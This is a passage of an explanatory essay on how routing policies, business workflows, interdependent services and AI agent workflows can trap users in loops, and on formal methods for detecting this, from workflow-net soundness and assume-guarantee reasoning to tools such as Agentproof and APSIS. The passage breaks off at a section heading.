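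BAD GADGET proves that this can happen, but neither the 1999 paper nor the 2002 one reports a known case of conflicting policies making a real network unstable. It is also less harmful to traffic than it looks. Laekhanukit, Vetta and Wilfong (2013), in *Routing regardless of Network Stability*, point out that studies of stability usually ignore the packets, the small units of data that the networks carry. The three networks never settle on their routes, but in all six of the repeating states a packet from any of them would still reach D. After step 2, for example, a packet from A would reach D through B and C. Packets travel in a circle only if all three networks are routing through a neighbour at once, which can happen if they all switch at the same moment.

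### Rules that keep routes stable

Constant switching can still slow traffic badly, so engineers looked for a way to prevent it. One idea was to collect every network's policies in a public register and check them for conflicts. Gao and Rexford (2001) pointed out in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* that companies might refuse to reveal their policies or fail to keep them up to date, and that the check could take a computer impractically long. Even a set of policies that passed might fail when a link broke, as in SURPRISE. Gao and Rexford therefore looked for rules that each network could follow without knowing the others' policies.

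Their rules rely on who pays whom. A customer network pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet. Two networks can also be peers, which carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. The Gao-Rexford conditions are:

- A network passes on a route that it learned from a provider or a peer only to its own customers.
- Nobody is their own provider, even indirectly. If A pays B and B pays C, then C doesn't pay A.
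- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.

Gao and Rexford proved that if these conditions hold, the networks always settle, whatever order they act in, and still do if any links or networks fail. The proof goes through the networks in two passes. The first starts with the networks that have no customers and works up from customers to the providers they pay. A network with a route through a customer will use one, so its choice depends only on customers that have already settled. The second pass works down from the top through the networks that have no route through a customer. Their providers have all settled by the time their turn comes. Some of their peers may not have, but those peers are also relying on a provider or another peer, and the first condition stops them from offering that route to a peer. Once a network has settled, it therefore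 has no reason to change its choice.

BAD GADGET can't satisfy the conditions. Suppose D is a customer of all three networks. A's direct route then goes through a customer, so A may prefer the route through B only if B is also its customer. Likewise, C must be a customer of B, and A must be a customer of C. Each network would be paying the next in a circle, which the second condition forbids.

Networks would mostly meet these conditions anyway. A network saves money by sending traffic through its customers, because it doesn't pay them to carry it, and it has no reason to carry traffic for its peers and providers for free. Gao and Rexford suggested that this might explain why nobody had yet seen a conflict like BAD GADGET. BGP itself does not enforce the conditions, so if this explanation is right, the internet's stability depended partly on business habits.

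Business habits can change, however. Griffin and colleagues noted that a large company may own several networks, which then have no financial reason to treat each other as customers and providers. Some networks may also want to use their peers more freely to spread the load. Gao and Rexford could allow peers and customers to rank equally, but only by further restricting which networks may be peers. They also acknowledged a separate cause of instability, which is that some routers compare routes in a way that can rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Nobody had a general solution to this problem at the time.

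### Which remedies carry over to people?

A limit on repetition is the easiest remedy to add, because nobody has to know what causes the loop. The phone system's maximum number of forwardings and the mail server's limit of 100 work the same whether a loop involves two stations or twenty. But a limit ends the loop without delivering the call or message.

Some limits only slow a loop down. Internet routers can use a technique called damping to temporarily ignore a route that keeps changing. Griffin and colleagues observed that damping makes a policy conflict run in "slow motion". It also makes the cause hard to find, because the symptoms look the same as those of a faulty router. The 14-day rule for tickets had much the same effect on the locked-out customers.

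A system can catch a loop sooner, often the first time round, if each message carries its own history. BGP already does this for routes. Each announcement lists the networks along the route, and a network rejects any route whose list already includes it. But the list doesn't help in BAD GADGET, because no route that a network adopts there visits the same network twice. Griffin and colleagues describe an extension that would also record the route changes that led to each announcement. In a conflict like BAD GADGET, this record would contain a cycle showing which networks were involved, and routers could then drop the routes responsible.

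Histories work only if every component preserves and reads them. The forwarding feature replaced Alice's number with Bob's, which erased the one fact that Carol's blocking depended on. Eli's email program ignored the mark on Dana's replies.

Ranking the participants prevents a loop from forming, but only if they all accept the same ranking. Networks could be ranked by who paid whom. Ann and Ben, who forwarded their calls to each other, are colleagues with no such ranking. A public service could rank its offices by authority and require every referral to go upwards, so that each chain of referrals would have to end. In Australia, by contrast, a complaint about a provider could go to the department and then back to the provider.

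Stopping a loop with a limit works better for networks than for people. When a mail server drops a message, the message stops using the network's capacity, and the sender usually gets a failure notice, still has a copy, and can resend it or phone the recipient. When a support system closes a ticket, the company's queue is shorter but the customer's account is still locked. A limit helps a person only if reaching it leads to something useful, such as a decision by someone with authority.

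People also don't carry a record of how many times they have gone around a loop. A message that has passed through 100 servers has 100 lines recording its path. When a customer opens a new ticket every two weeks, however, the system may treat the twentieth as if it were the first, unless someone has designed it to connect them.

Under Moore's standard for automatic email, the sender's address on a service's reply should normally reach the person who maintains the service, so that anyone who gets a wrong answer can ask for a correction. Kaplan had no such address for his rejected tax form.

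## Can a pipeline be checked for traps before it runs?

Gao and Rexford saw little hope of checking the whole internet's routing policies in advance. A single organisation has a better chance, because it can collect its own rules and search them for traps before any customer runs into one. Researchers who study business processes have been developing such checks since the 1990s, and in 2026 several groups adapted them to AI agents.

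### Workflow nets and soundness

The classic check uses *workflow nets*, which the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst introduced in *Verification of Workflow Nets* (1997). A workflow net is a kind of Petri net, a diagram made of places and transitions. Places hold tokens, which show how far a case has got. Transitions are steps, such as "send questionnaire". A transition can happen when every place that feeds it holds a token. When it happens, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to. A workflow net has one start place and one end place, and everything else lies on a path between them. Each case begins with one token in the start place.

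Tokens allow one case to be in two places at once. *Soundness of Workflow Nets* (van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a company that handles complaints. Registering a complaint puts a token on each of two branches. On one, the company sends the customer a questionnaire and either processes the answers or gives up after a time limit. On the other, it deals with the complaint, and may have to repeat this if a check finds a problem. It archives the complaint only when both branches have finished.

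A workflow net is *sound* if it meets three conditions:

- Option to complete: whatever has happened so far, the case can still reach the state with one token in the end place and none anywhere else.
- Proper completion: when a token arrives in the end place, no other tokens remain.
- No dead transitions: every step can happen in at least one possible run.

The second condition follows from the first because every step that removes tokens also adds at least one. A leftover token could move around but never disappear, so the case could never reach the clean final state.

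Van der Aalst also proved a theorem that lets people test for soundness with older methods for Petri nets. The test adds one transition that moves the token from the end place back to the start, so that every finished case begins a new one. The original net is sound if and only if the resulting net is live and bounded. A Petri net is *live* if, from every state it can reach, every transition can still happen at some later point. It is *bounded* if it has only finitely many reachable states, so tokens can't pile up without limit.

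In a sound net, each round ends with only one token, in the end place, so the added transition restores the starting state, and everything that could happen in the first round can happen again. Conversely, if the closed net is live, the added transition can always happen again, so a token can always reach the end place. If a round could leave tokens behind, they would accumulate, and the net would be unbounded.

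### An exit that is possible and an exit that is certain

The option to complete means that from every point a case can reach, at least one route leads to an exit. In temporal logic, which describes how events can unfold over time, this is written AG EF exit. AG means "at every point in every possible course of events", and EF means "some continuation eventually reaches".

A stronger requirement is AF exit, which means that every possible course of events eventually reaches an exit. The locked-account process fails this test even for owners who have the phone, because an owner could mistype the code every time and never get back in. It would still satisfy AG EF exit for them, because one correct code is enough. Van der Aalst and colleagues point out that requiring certain completion would rule out every process that allows a loop. To get from possible completion to certain completion, they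 assume *strong fairness*, meaning that in any endless run, every transition happens infinitely often. They consider this reasonable for workflows because people or programs make all the choices.

But the assumption can be far too generous for a trapped customer. Suppose the diagram includes an arrow for a manager who unlocks an account by hand. AG EF exit then holds for all 2,000 locked-out owners, because it requires only that the manager could unlock their accounts. Strong fairness adds the assumption that the manager eventually will. Anyone checking for trapping loops therefore has to leave out arrows that depend on the company's goodwill, or treat the company as an opponent, like Adam in Horn's games. Even then, the check doesn't measure how long people wait, so a lottery that occasionally sends a ticket to an employee would pass.

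*Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that certain AI agent workflows always stop, and acknowledges that this guarantee is weaker than soundness. The company's 14-day rule for tickets gives the same kind of guarantee, but it doesn't let anybody back in.

### Running the check on the locked accounts

If a process has a finite number of states, a computer can find every trap in three steps:

1. Follow the arrows forwards from the start and mark every state they reach.
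2. Follow the arrows backwards from the exits and mark every state that can reach one.
3. Subtract the second set from the first.

A person can reach any remaining state but can't get from there to an exit. Every arrow from a remaining state leads to another remaining state, because otherwise the first would also have a route to an exit. The method finds deadlocks as well as loops, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the diagram.

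The locked-account example has six states, two of which are exits: "back in" and the staff decision. Going forwards from "locked out", the arrows lead to the identity check and the chatbot, then to "back in" and the open ticket, and then to the staff decision, so the first set contains all six states. Tracing the arrows backwards leads from "back in" to the identity check and from the staff decision to the open ticket. "Locked out" and the chatbot each have an arrow to the identity check, so they can reach an exit too. The second set therefore also contains all six states. Subtracting it from the first leaves nothing, so the process passes.

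Now suppose each state also records whether the customer still has the phone. This makes 12 states, in two halves with no arrows between them, because nothing in the process gives anyone their old number back. The arrow from the identity check to "back in" exists only in the half with the phone. The arrow from the open ticket to a staff decision disappears from both halves, because it requires a reply from a verified account, which a customer who is still locked out doesn't have.

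| | Phone ignored | Phone recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from the start | all 6 states | 5 with the phone, 4 without |
| Of these, able to reach an exit | all 6 | the 5 with the phone |
| Left after subtraction | none | the 4 without the phone |

The four states left over are the trap that the 2,000 owners are in, so the process fails.

The second run also shows that nobody can get a staff decision, with or without the phone, which breaks the third soundness condition. The company could have noticed this problem without thinking about phones, by asking who could reply to the ticket.

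The algorithm was the same in both runs, so the quality of a check like this depends on how accurately it models the user. The conditions on the arrows suggest what that model should include. Wherever a step requires something, such as a code, a document or a working login, the designer can ask whether some people will never have it. But someone still has to know that phone companies reassign old numbers, which isn't in any of the company's own rules.

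Workflow specialists ran into the same problem. *Soundness of Data-Aware Processes with Arithmetic Conditions* (2022) describes the standard definition of soundness as insufficient when data affect what can happen. In *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models* (2018), de Leoni, Felli and Montali made each state record both the position of the tokens and the facts of the case. In their example, a bank handles loan requests, and one of the final steps is to open the loan, which can happen only if the bank has accepted the request. The process turns out to be unsound once the check takes that decision into account.

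A loan amount can take infinitely many values, so a check can't try each one. But if the process only compares the amount with fixed limits, such as €15,000, testing a few representative amounts is enough. De Leoni and colleagues used this to build a working check. It doesn't cover every process, because no algorithm can decide soundness in general once the steps can do arithmetic on the data.

Modeling the user better would still not reveal that a component might fail. At X, a check that recorded who could log in would probably have ruled out two of the three supposed exits. But it would have accepted the third, registering the security key again, because that step was supposed to work. A designer could prepare for such failures by deleting one arrow at a time and repeating the check. If deleting an arrow traps people, they depend on that step always working.

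### Error rates in real process models

Companies' own process diagrams often fail these checks. Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst (2007), in *On the Correlation between Process Model Metrics and Errors*, tested 2,003 models that practitioners had drawn as event-driven process chains, a type of flowchart, and found errors such as deadlocks in 215 of them.

| Collection | Models | With errors | Share |
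|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model of the software company SAP | 604 | 126 | 20.9% |
| German service-sector project | 381 | 37 | 9.7% |
| Austrian financial-industry project | 935 | 31 | 3.3% |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| All | 2,003 | 215 | 10.7% |

The result depends heavily on the test. A year earlier, *Faulty EPCs in the SAP Reference Model* (Mendling, Moser and colleagues, 2006) reported errors in only 34 of the same number of SAP models, or 5.6%. It used a weaker standard called *relaxed soundness*, which requires only that each step belongs to at least one run that finishes properly. The figure is therefore a lower bound, as the paper says.

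Relaxed soundness assumes a responsible user who avoids the bad routes, but ordinary soundness, which van der Aalst and colleagues call "lunacy proof", does not. The stricter standard suits a public service better, because a customer choosing between a chatbot and a form can't see which one leads to a dead end.

One typical SAP error came from mixing up two things that a company tracks. In a recruitment model, one part followed a vacant position and another followed applications for it, and each part could look sensible when read alone. The model assumed one application per position, so it deadlocked if several people applied.

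Larger models were more likely to have errors. Models with errors had an average of 43 elements, compared with 18 for the rest, and more than half of the models with at least 48 elements had errors. Mendling and colleagues suggest that people lose track of how the parts of a large model relate to each other.

A check can be fast enough for a designer to run after every change. In *Analysis on Demand*, Fahland and colleagues (2011) compared three methods on 735 industrial models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields, and found that a check can take just a few milliseconds. Checking after every change also helps when one fault hides another, a problem that Prinz and Choi describe in *BPMNinvest* for tools that work by exploring states. If every run gets stuck at the third step, for example, such a tool never explores the fourth.

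These error rates don't show how many services trap people. Some of the errors would do little harm, and SAP's reference model was documentation for its software, so a mistake in a diagram wasn't necessarily a mistake in the program. The checks could also miss traps. The flowcharts mostly show the order of steps and include little about the people going through them, so a flowchart of the locked-account process could easily have been among the 1,788 that passed.

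### Checking the workflows of AI agents

Programmers often build AI agents with a framework, a software kit in which they connect calls to language models, tools and human reviewers into a workflow. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that extracts the diagram automatically from four of these frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). It then makes six structural checks:

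- Every exit is reachable from the start.
- Every reachable step can itself reach an exit.
- Every step except an exit has an arrow leading out.
- Every arrow from a router, a step that chooses where to go next, carries the label "conditional".
- The workflow includes a human step, if the operator requires one.
- Every tool step names the tools it uses.

The second is the subtraction described above, which Xavier and colleagues call reverse reachability. When a check fails, Agentproof can show the programmer a path that leads to the fault. In one workflow, an agent sorts incoming emails, drafts replies and sends them. The programmer has added a drafting step for normal emails but forgotten to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails get an answer, while normal ones stop at the draft without any error message. A test that used only urgent emails would miss the missing connection.

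Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows and found structural defects in five, which they report as 27%. They had built all 18 and deliberately included common mistakes, so the result tests the tool but can't show how many real workflows are faulty. Only three of the five defects would leave a run stranded. Two were dead ends, and the third was a brainstorming session in which agents took turns forever. The other two defects were a wrongly labelled arrow and a tool step that named no tool. Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step, though some of these did low-risk work that arguably didn't need one.

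Agentproof assumes that a run can take any arrow in the diagram. When it checks that something can't happen, such as an agent deleting a database, the worst result of this assumption is a false alarm. But when it checks for an exit, it can miss a trap, because an arrow that a particular customer can never take still counts as their way out. This happened in the first run on the locked accounts.

The tool also doesn't assess what the language models write. An agent that could finish but keeps retrying will pass the check, because an exit remains possible. If the program changes its own workflow while running, someone has to repeat the check. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would mistake a step called "manager approval" for a call to a language model. The diagram covers only what the programmer has built, so it leaves out the customer,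 other companies and any department with a separate system.

### How the number of states grows

Adding these missing facts increases the number of states to check. Recording one yes-or-no fact about the customer turned six states into 12. Ten such facts would produce 6,144 states, and 30 would produce more than six billion. But a designer can leave out any fact that no step depends on.

This growth is milder when Agentproof checks rules about the order of events, such as "a human must review each email after the agent drafts it". Agentproof turns the rule into a small automaton, a diagram that tracks whether a review is due, and pairs each of its states with each step of the workflow. The largest combination in the tests had 12 steps and two automaton states, or 24 pairs. A rule that something must happen within *k* steps needs *k* + 2 states, and combining two rules multiplies their numbers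 of states.

The agent workflows had five to 12 steps, which is tiny for these methods. On artificial diagrams with 5,000 steps, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second.

Parallel branches can cause much faster growth. A case with 20 branches, each either finished or unfinished, has more than a million possible combinations, even though the workflow net is small. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (2022) explains that checking soundness is EXPSPACE-hard in general, so in the worst case the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the net. Checking is much easier for *free-choice* nets, in which the options at each decision don't depend on what is happening in other branches.

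A tool can often shrink the net first, for example by merging two places that always follow one another. Mendling and colleagues applied such reduction rules to their 2,003 models and had to explore the states of only the 156 that the rules could not fully reduce.

Processes that allow cancellation are harder to check. If a customer withdraws an application, the company may want to drop every enquiry connected with it, whatever stage each has reached. Van der Aalst and colleagues showed that once a net can include steps like this, no algorithm can decide soundness in every case. They left open whether one stricter version of soundness could be decided, and *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) proved that it cannot. These results rule out a method that works for every net, but a computer can still check a particular process if it has few enough states to go through them all.

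### Faults that the shape doesn't reveal

Checking only how the steps in an agent workflow are connected would miss most reported bugs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 reports from users and developers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 as faults in the workflow's logic. About a quarter of these were visible in the connections between steps. The rest depended on what the steps did. For example, two steps running in parallel might save their results in the same place, so that one result overwrote the other.

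Their tool, APSIS, therefore adds labels to the diagram, such as which inputs a step must have before it can start. Chen and colleagues tested it on 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each. The structural checks alone found 50% of the faults, and adding the labels raised this to 84%. For workflows that stalled or never stopped, the share rose from 24% to 81%. The frameworks' own checks accepted all 135 faulty workflows. When Chen and colleagues asked language models to look for faults, the models found 77% to 88% of them but also reported faults in about half to two-thirds of the corrected versions.

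APSIS also found 36 new bugs in open-source projects. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One project limited how many times a helper agent could fail, but the counter reset whenever the program set the agent up again, so the agent could never reach the limit. The 14-day limit on the locked-out customers' tickets restarted in the same way.

Other tools give firmer guarantees, but only under certain assumptions. *Lean4Agent* (2026) proves that each step of a workflow will have what it needs if every language model can produce what its step's description specifies. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a way to generate the agents' programs from one overall plan so that the agents cannot deadlock. It leaves for future work the case of a language model that never replies.

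APSIS treats a human checkpoint as an end state, because a run may pause there to wait for approval. This makes sense for catching runaway programs, since a paused agent has stopped spending money, but less sense for the person whose request is waiting. Buttfield-Addison reached several people at Apple, and none of them could reopen his account. Finding a trap like his would require a diagram that records which employees can decide the case and treats only their decisions as exits.

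## Why is it not enough to check each part?

The checks in the previous section need a diagram of the whole process. Often nobody has one, because the parts belong to different organisations and each can test only its own. These separate tests can miss a trapping loop even when the process has only two parts.

### Two services that rely on each other

In an invented example, an email provider lets customers who have forgotten their password back in with a code it sends to their phone number. A phone company replaces lost SIM cards (the chips that tie a phone to its number) for customers who click a link it sends to their email address.

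Each company tests its own procedure. The email provider tries its procedure on a thousand customers who have a working phone, and all of them get back into their mailboxes. The phone company tries its procedure on a thousand customers who can read their email, and all of them get a new SIM card. Each procedure always finishes if the other service is available.

Then a thief steals a customer's phone. She buys a new one, but she doesn't know her email password, because the old phone always filled it in. The email provider sends a code to the stolen SIM card, and the phone company sends a link to the mailbox she can't open.

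A customer can have both services, only email, only the phone, or neither. Anyone with at least one service can get back to having both, but anyone with neither is stuck. Testing with more customers wouldn't have revealed this, because each company chose customers who still had the other service.

### Promises that depend on each other

In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, engineers who verify software in parts write down what each part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. Most parts need some assumption. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) give the example of a circuit that is designed to receive a 0 or a 1 on an input wire and may behave bizarrely if the voltage is somewhere in between.

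To prove something about the whole system, an engineer verifies each part under an assumption about the other parts, then shows that their guarantees make the assumption true. The email provider guarantees access if the phone company eventually restores the number, and the phone company guarantees the number if the email provider eventually restores access. Each guarantee is exactly what the other company assumes, but this does not prove that the customer gets both back.

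This reasoning is circular, but reasoning of this kind is sometimes valid, depending on the type of property. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, which is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the value of *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Both values start at 0.

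- Safety: *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the reverse. Both values do stay at 0 forever.
- Liveness: *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* eventually becomes 1, and the reverse. Both statements are true, but neither value ever becomes 1.

In the safety case, if something went wrong, there would be a first moment when one of the values changed. The program that changed it would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which neither program ever does. The liveness case has no such moment, because its failures are what Abadi and Lamport describe as "sins of omission", which do not happen at any particular instant.

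The two companies behave like the two programs, where 1 means the customer has the service and 0 means she doesn't. A customer who starts with neither service never gets either.

The companies also have a safety property to protect, which is that a thief who has neither the phone nor the mailbox should never get either. The email provider would admit the thief only after the phone company had handed over the number, and the phone company would hand it over only after the email provider had admitted the thief. Neither can make the first mistake, so the circular argument is valid and the thief stays out. But the argument doesn't depend on the person being a thief, so it also proves that an owner who has lost both services will never get either back.

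Abadi and Lamport also point out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An email provider that never restored an account would never give one to a thief. Checking for deadlocks wouldn't help much either, because the two companies can keep sending codes and links indefinitely without deadlocking. *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* (2023) classes the absence of deadlocks as a safety property and the ability to always finish as a liveness property.

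The main theorem of the 1993 paper allows circular reasoning as long as all the assumptions are safety properties, though the guarantees can include liveness. This means a part can be guaranteed to finish eventually if the guarantee assumes only that the other parts do nothing wrong, not that they finish too.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a company breaks the promise "within ten days" at a definite moment. Suppose each company promises to restore its service within ten days of the theft, unless the other company has already missed its own deadline. At the end of day ten, the customer still has neither service. Both companies have broken their promises, because neither had missed its deadline earlier and given the other an excuse. A reviewer who examined either company alone could have seen that its procedure couldn't support the promise.

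### An order for the promises

Some systems work even though their parts wait for each other. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) considers a processor that carries out several instructions at once in separate units. Unit A may need a result from unit B, and a moment later B may need one from A. To prove that A always eventually produces a result, an engineer has to assume that B does, and to prove it for B, the engineer has to assume it for A.

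An instruction in this processor waits only for instructions that entered before it, unlike in the similar-looking problem with the email and the phone. McMillan proves that every instruction eventually receives its inputs and eventually produces its result. To prove that an instruction arriving at time *t* receives its inputs, he assumes only that instructions that arrived up to time *t* − 1 produce their results. To prove that it produces its own result, he can assume that instructions that arrived up to and including time *t* receive their inputs.

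The method treats each omission as happening at a specific time. A promise fails at time *t* if a request that arrives at time *t* never gets an answer. An engineer can then look for the first failure, as in the safety argument, and show that there can't be one.

McMillan's general rule arranges the promises in an order. A proof that a promise holds at time *t* can use any promise up to time *t* − 1, but at time *t* it can use only promises earlier in the order than the one being proved. The order must be *well-founded*, which means that no sequence of earlier and earlier promises goes on forever. Every chain of reasoning therefore ends at a promise that can be proved without relying on another.

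McMillan used the rule to verify a processor design with any number of registers and execution units. The proof needed only five automated checks, each with at most 20 state variables, and took 3.2 seconds on a 1990s computer. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, later used a theorem prover to confirm that an assume-guarantee rule of McMillan's is sound. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Pnueli's older method for liveness allowed a proof to use only properties from an earlier stage, which rules out circular reasoning.

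The rule can't be used to prove that the customer gets her services back, which is the correct result. Suppose she asks for a password reset on Monday. That request depends on a SIM replacement requested on Monday or later, which in turn depends on a password reset requested on Monday or later. No earlier request has an answer that would allow the others to be answered.

A service may be free of traps even if its engineers can't prove it one part at a time. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound rules for verifying systems in parts cannot prove some true statements, typically liveness properties.

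### Controllers that block each other

Control engineers met the same problem in machines. Ramadge and Wonham founded *supervisory control theory* in the 1980s to control systems that change state through separate events, such as factories. A controller, called a supervisor, monitors the events and can prevent some of them. For example, it can prevent a motor from starting, but it can't prevent a machine from breaking down. The designer marks the states in which a task is complete. A system is *nonblocking* if it can reach a marked state from every state it can get into, much like the "option to complete" in the definition of soundness.

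A factory may have dozens of rules, and one controller for all of them can be enormous. Wonham and Ramadge's *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (1988) therefore studies when a designer can build a small controller for each rule and run them together. But two controllers that are each nonblocking can block when combined.

Suppose an office completes a file once it receives two original certificates, and a registry finishes its work once it issues one certificate per person. Each can always finish on its own, the office if certificates keep arriving and the registry by issuing one. Together they get stuck after the first certificate, because the office still needs a second. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) gives an equally small example with two automata and only one kind of event.

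The controllers also have to be *nonconflicting*. Any sequence of events that both allow must either be complete for both or be able to continue, with both allowing each step, until it is. "One certificate issued" fails this condition because the office needs a second certificate and the registry won't issue one. Testing the controllers separately can't establish the condition, because it depends on both. It holds automatically if every state counts as complete, so controllers whose only job is to prevent bad events never conflict in this sense.

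Designers can resolve a conflict by adding a coordinator, a controller that oversees the others. But a coordinator can only block events, so it can keep a system out of a trap but can't release anyone already in one. It also can't block a theft, so to protect the customer it would have to act when she registers. For example, if her mailbox is the only way to replace her SIM card, the coordinator could refuse to let her phone number be the only way to recover that mailbox.

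### The cost of checking everything

The obvious response is to combine all the parts and check the result. Masopust sets out how hard this is when each part is nonblocking by itself:

| Parts | Difficulty of checking the combination |
|---|---|
| Any number, with no shared events | no check needed, because it never blocks |
| A fixed number, such as two | polynomial time |
| Any number, with one shared event | NP-complete |
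| Any number, with several shared events | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate as the parts get larger. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. A single shared event can be as simple as the tick of a common clock, so parts that barely interact can still be hard to check together.

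Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, found that deciding whether any controller can make a system of many parts behave exactly as specified is also PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but probably take a very large amount of time.

These results describe the worst cases. Masopust cites a program that checked several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers. The email provider and the phone company are only two parts with a few states each, so a computer could check them instantly. The difficulty is that neither company has a reason to ask for the other's recovery rules.

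### Spera's theorem about forbidden capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves a theorem about AI agents whose conclusion sounds the same. The paper treats an agent as a set of capabilities, such as searching a database or sending an email. Rules describe which capabilities together produce a new one. The *closure* of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains *A* and everything the rules can produce from it. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

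The proof uses three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*, which is forbidden.

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, so the first agent is safe.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, so the second agent is safe.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, so the two together are unsafe.

For instance, one agent might be able to read patients' medical records and another to post on a public website. Together they could publish the records.

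Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's contribution is applying it to AI agents. It examines 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks and reports that 42.6% contain at least one step that needs several capabilities at once. An automated rule identified many of these steps, and Spera had not yet repeated the test on two further benchmarks. The figure suggests that these steps are common, but it doesn't measure how often they cause harm.

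The theorem is consistent with Abadi and Lamport's result that circular reasoning about safety is valid, because their method requires the engineer to check every assumption against the other parts. The first agent is safe only if nobody supplies *u*₂, and the second agent supplies it, so this assume-guarantee check would reject the combination.

Spera's theorem also doesn't show that combining parts can trap people. Capabilities in this model are permanent, so adding an agent can only make the closure larger. The larger closure may contain a new danger, but it still contains any exit that was there before.

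The email and phone example has two rules in this model: email produces a phone number, and a phone number produces email. The model correctly leaves a customer who starts with neither stuck. But a customer who starts with both keeps both forever, because the model has no step for losing a phone. To describe how someone falls into a trap, a model needs steps that take something away, such as a theft, a lock, a reset or a withdrawn permission.

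The two failures can also occur separately. Spera's failure requires a rule that combines at least two capabilities. Each rule in the email and phone example needs only one, so combining two safe sets there is always safe, but the customer can still get stuck.

Two of the paper's other theorems appear to be wrong, though the main one doesn't depend on them. According to one, a capability adds less when the agent already has more. But in the paper's own example, *u*₁ adds one capability to an empty set and two to a set that contains *u*₂, because it then also brings *f*. If the other theorem were right, there would probably be no fast way to tell whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that it would become safe if it lost any one member. But a computer can check this quickly by working out the closure of the whole set, and then the closure with each member removed in turn.

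### When local checks are enough

Parts can depend on each other without any need to check the whole, as long as the dependence never goes round in a circle. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, proved this for systems whose rules take the form "this action needs that condition". For example, a drill may start only if a sensor shows that the workpiece is the right way up. They draw a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each component that a rule restricts to each component that the rule mentions. If the graph has no cycles, the combined system is nonblocking, provided that it meets several other conditions. The most important are:

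- No two components share an event.
- Each component, left to itself, can get from any of its states to any other, and at least one of its states is marked.
- The rules restrict only events that a controller can switch off, with at most one rule for each event.

The proof starts with the components that depend on nothing, such as sensors, which can reach all their states. A component that depends only on them can therefore always get the conditions it needs, so it can reach all its states too. The same argument applies to the components that depend on those, and so on through the whole graph.

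A cycle doesn't prove that a system will block. Goorden and colleagues show two systems with the same cyclic graph, only one of which blocks. If the phone company also replaced SIM cards for anyone who brought a passport to a shop, the email and phone services would still form a cycle, but a customer with a passport could get out.

Even so, knowing where the cycles are saves a lot of work, because engineers need to check only the components in a cycle and those that depend on them. Goorden and colleagues tried this on the controls of a Dutch road tunnel, which have about 10²²⁶ possible states. Two established methods ran out of memory on the full model, one while building the controllers and the other while checking them for conflicts. Goorden and colleagues used the dependency graph to reduce 492 component models to 157, and a computer then built a controller in 19.4 seconds.

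In a service for people, it is easy to overlook the condition that each component can always return to any of its states. In the locked-account example, the identity check depended on the phone number but not vice versa, so that part of the process had no cycle. It still trapped people because they could never get their old numbers back.

Parts that depend on each other in a circle can still be safe to combine if they share a *measure of progress*. Each request gets a whole number, and every step by any part must lower it. The number can't fall below zero, so the steps must run out. *Regular Model Checking Revisited (Technical Report)* (2020) describes the general form of such a proof. It needs an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout, and a well-founded ranking in which every step leads downwards. The Gao-Rexford conditions for internet routing also rely on a ranking, based on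 who pays whom.

Once everyone has agreed on the measure, each organisation can check its own steps without seeing anyone else's. Besides requiring the measure to count down, the agreement must ensure that a case always has another step available until it reaches an exit, that the measure reaches zero only when someone has decided the case, and that no part raises the measure. For example, if the measure is the number of missing documents, it rises when a form expires while another office is considering the case.

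For the customer with the stolen phone, the natural measure is the number of services she has lost, which is two. Sending her another code or link doesn't change that number. At least one of the companies has to offer a step, such as the passport check, that reduces it to one without using the other service.

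## What changes when the parts are language models?

In the locked-account example, fixed rules decided when a customer could leave the loop. A correct code always worked, and a ticket without a verified reply always closed. When a language model does part of the work, whether a loop ends can depend on what the model writes.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in bisheng, an open-source project. The loop sends a conversation to a model, which can either answer or request a web search. If the model requests a search, the program adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting searches. This normally happens after a search or two, but the loop has no maximum number of searches or time limit, so nothing guarantees that it ends.

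Agentproof would accept this loop because its check doesn't measure how likely the model is to stop, or whether some requests make stopping much less likely.

### Unequal chances of getting out

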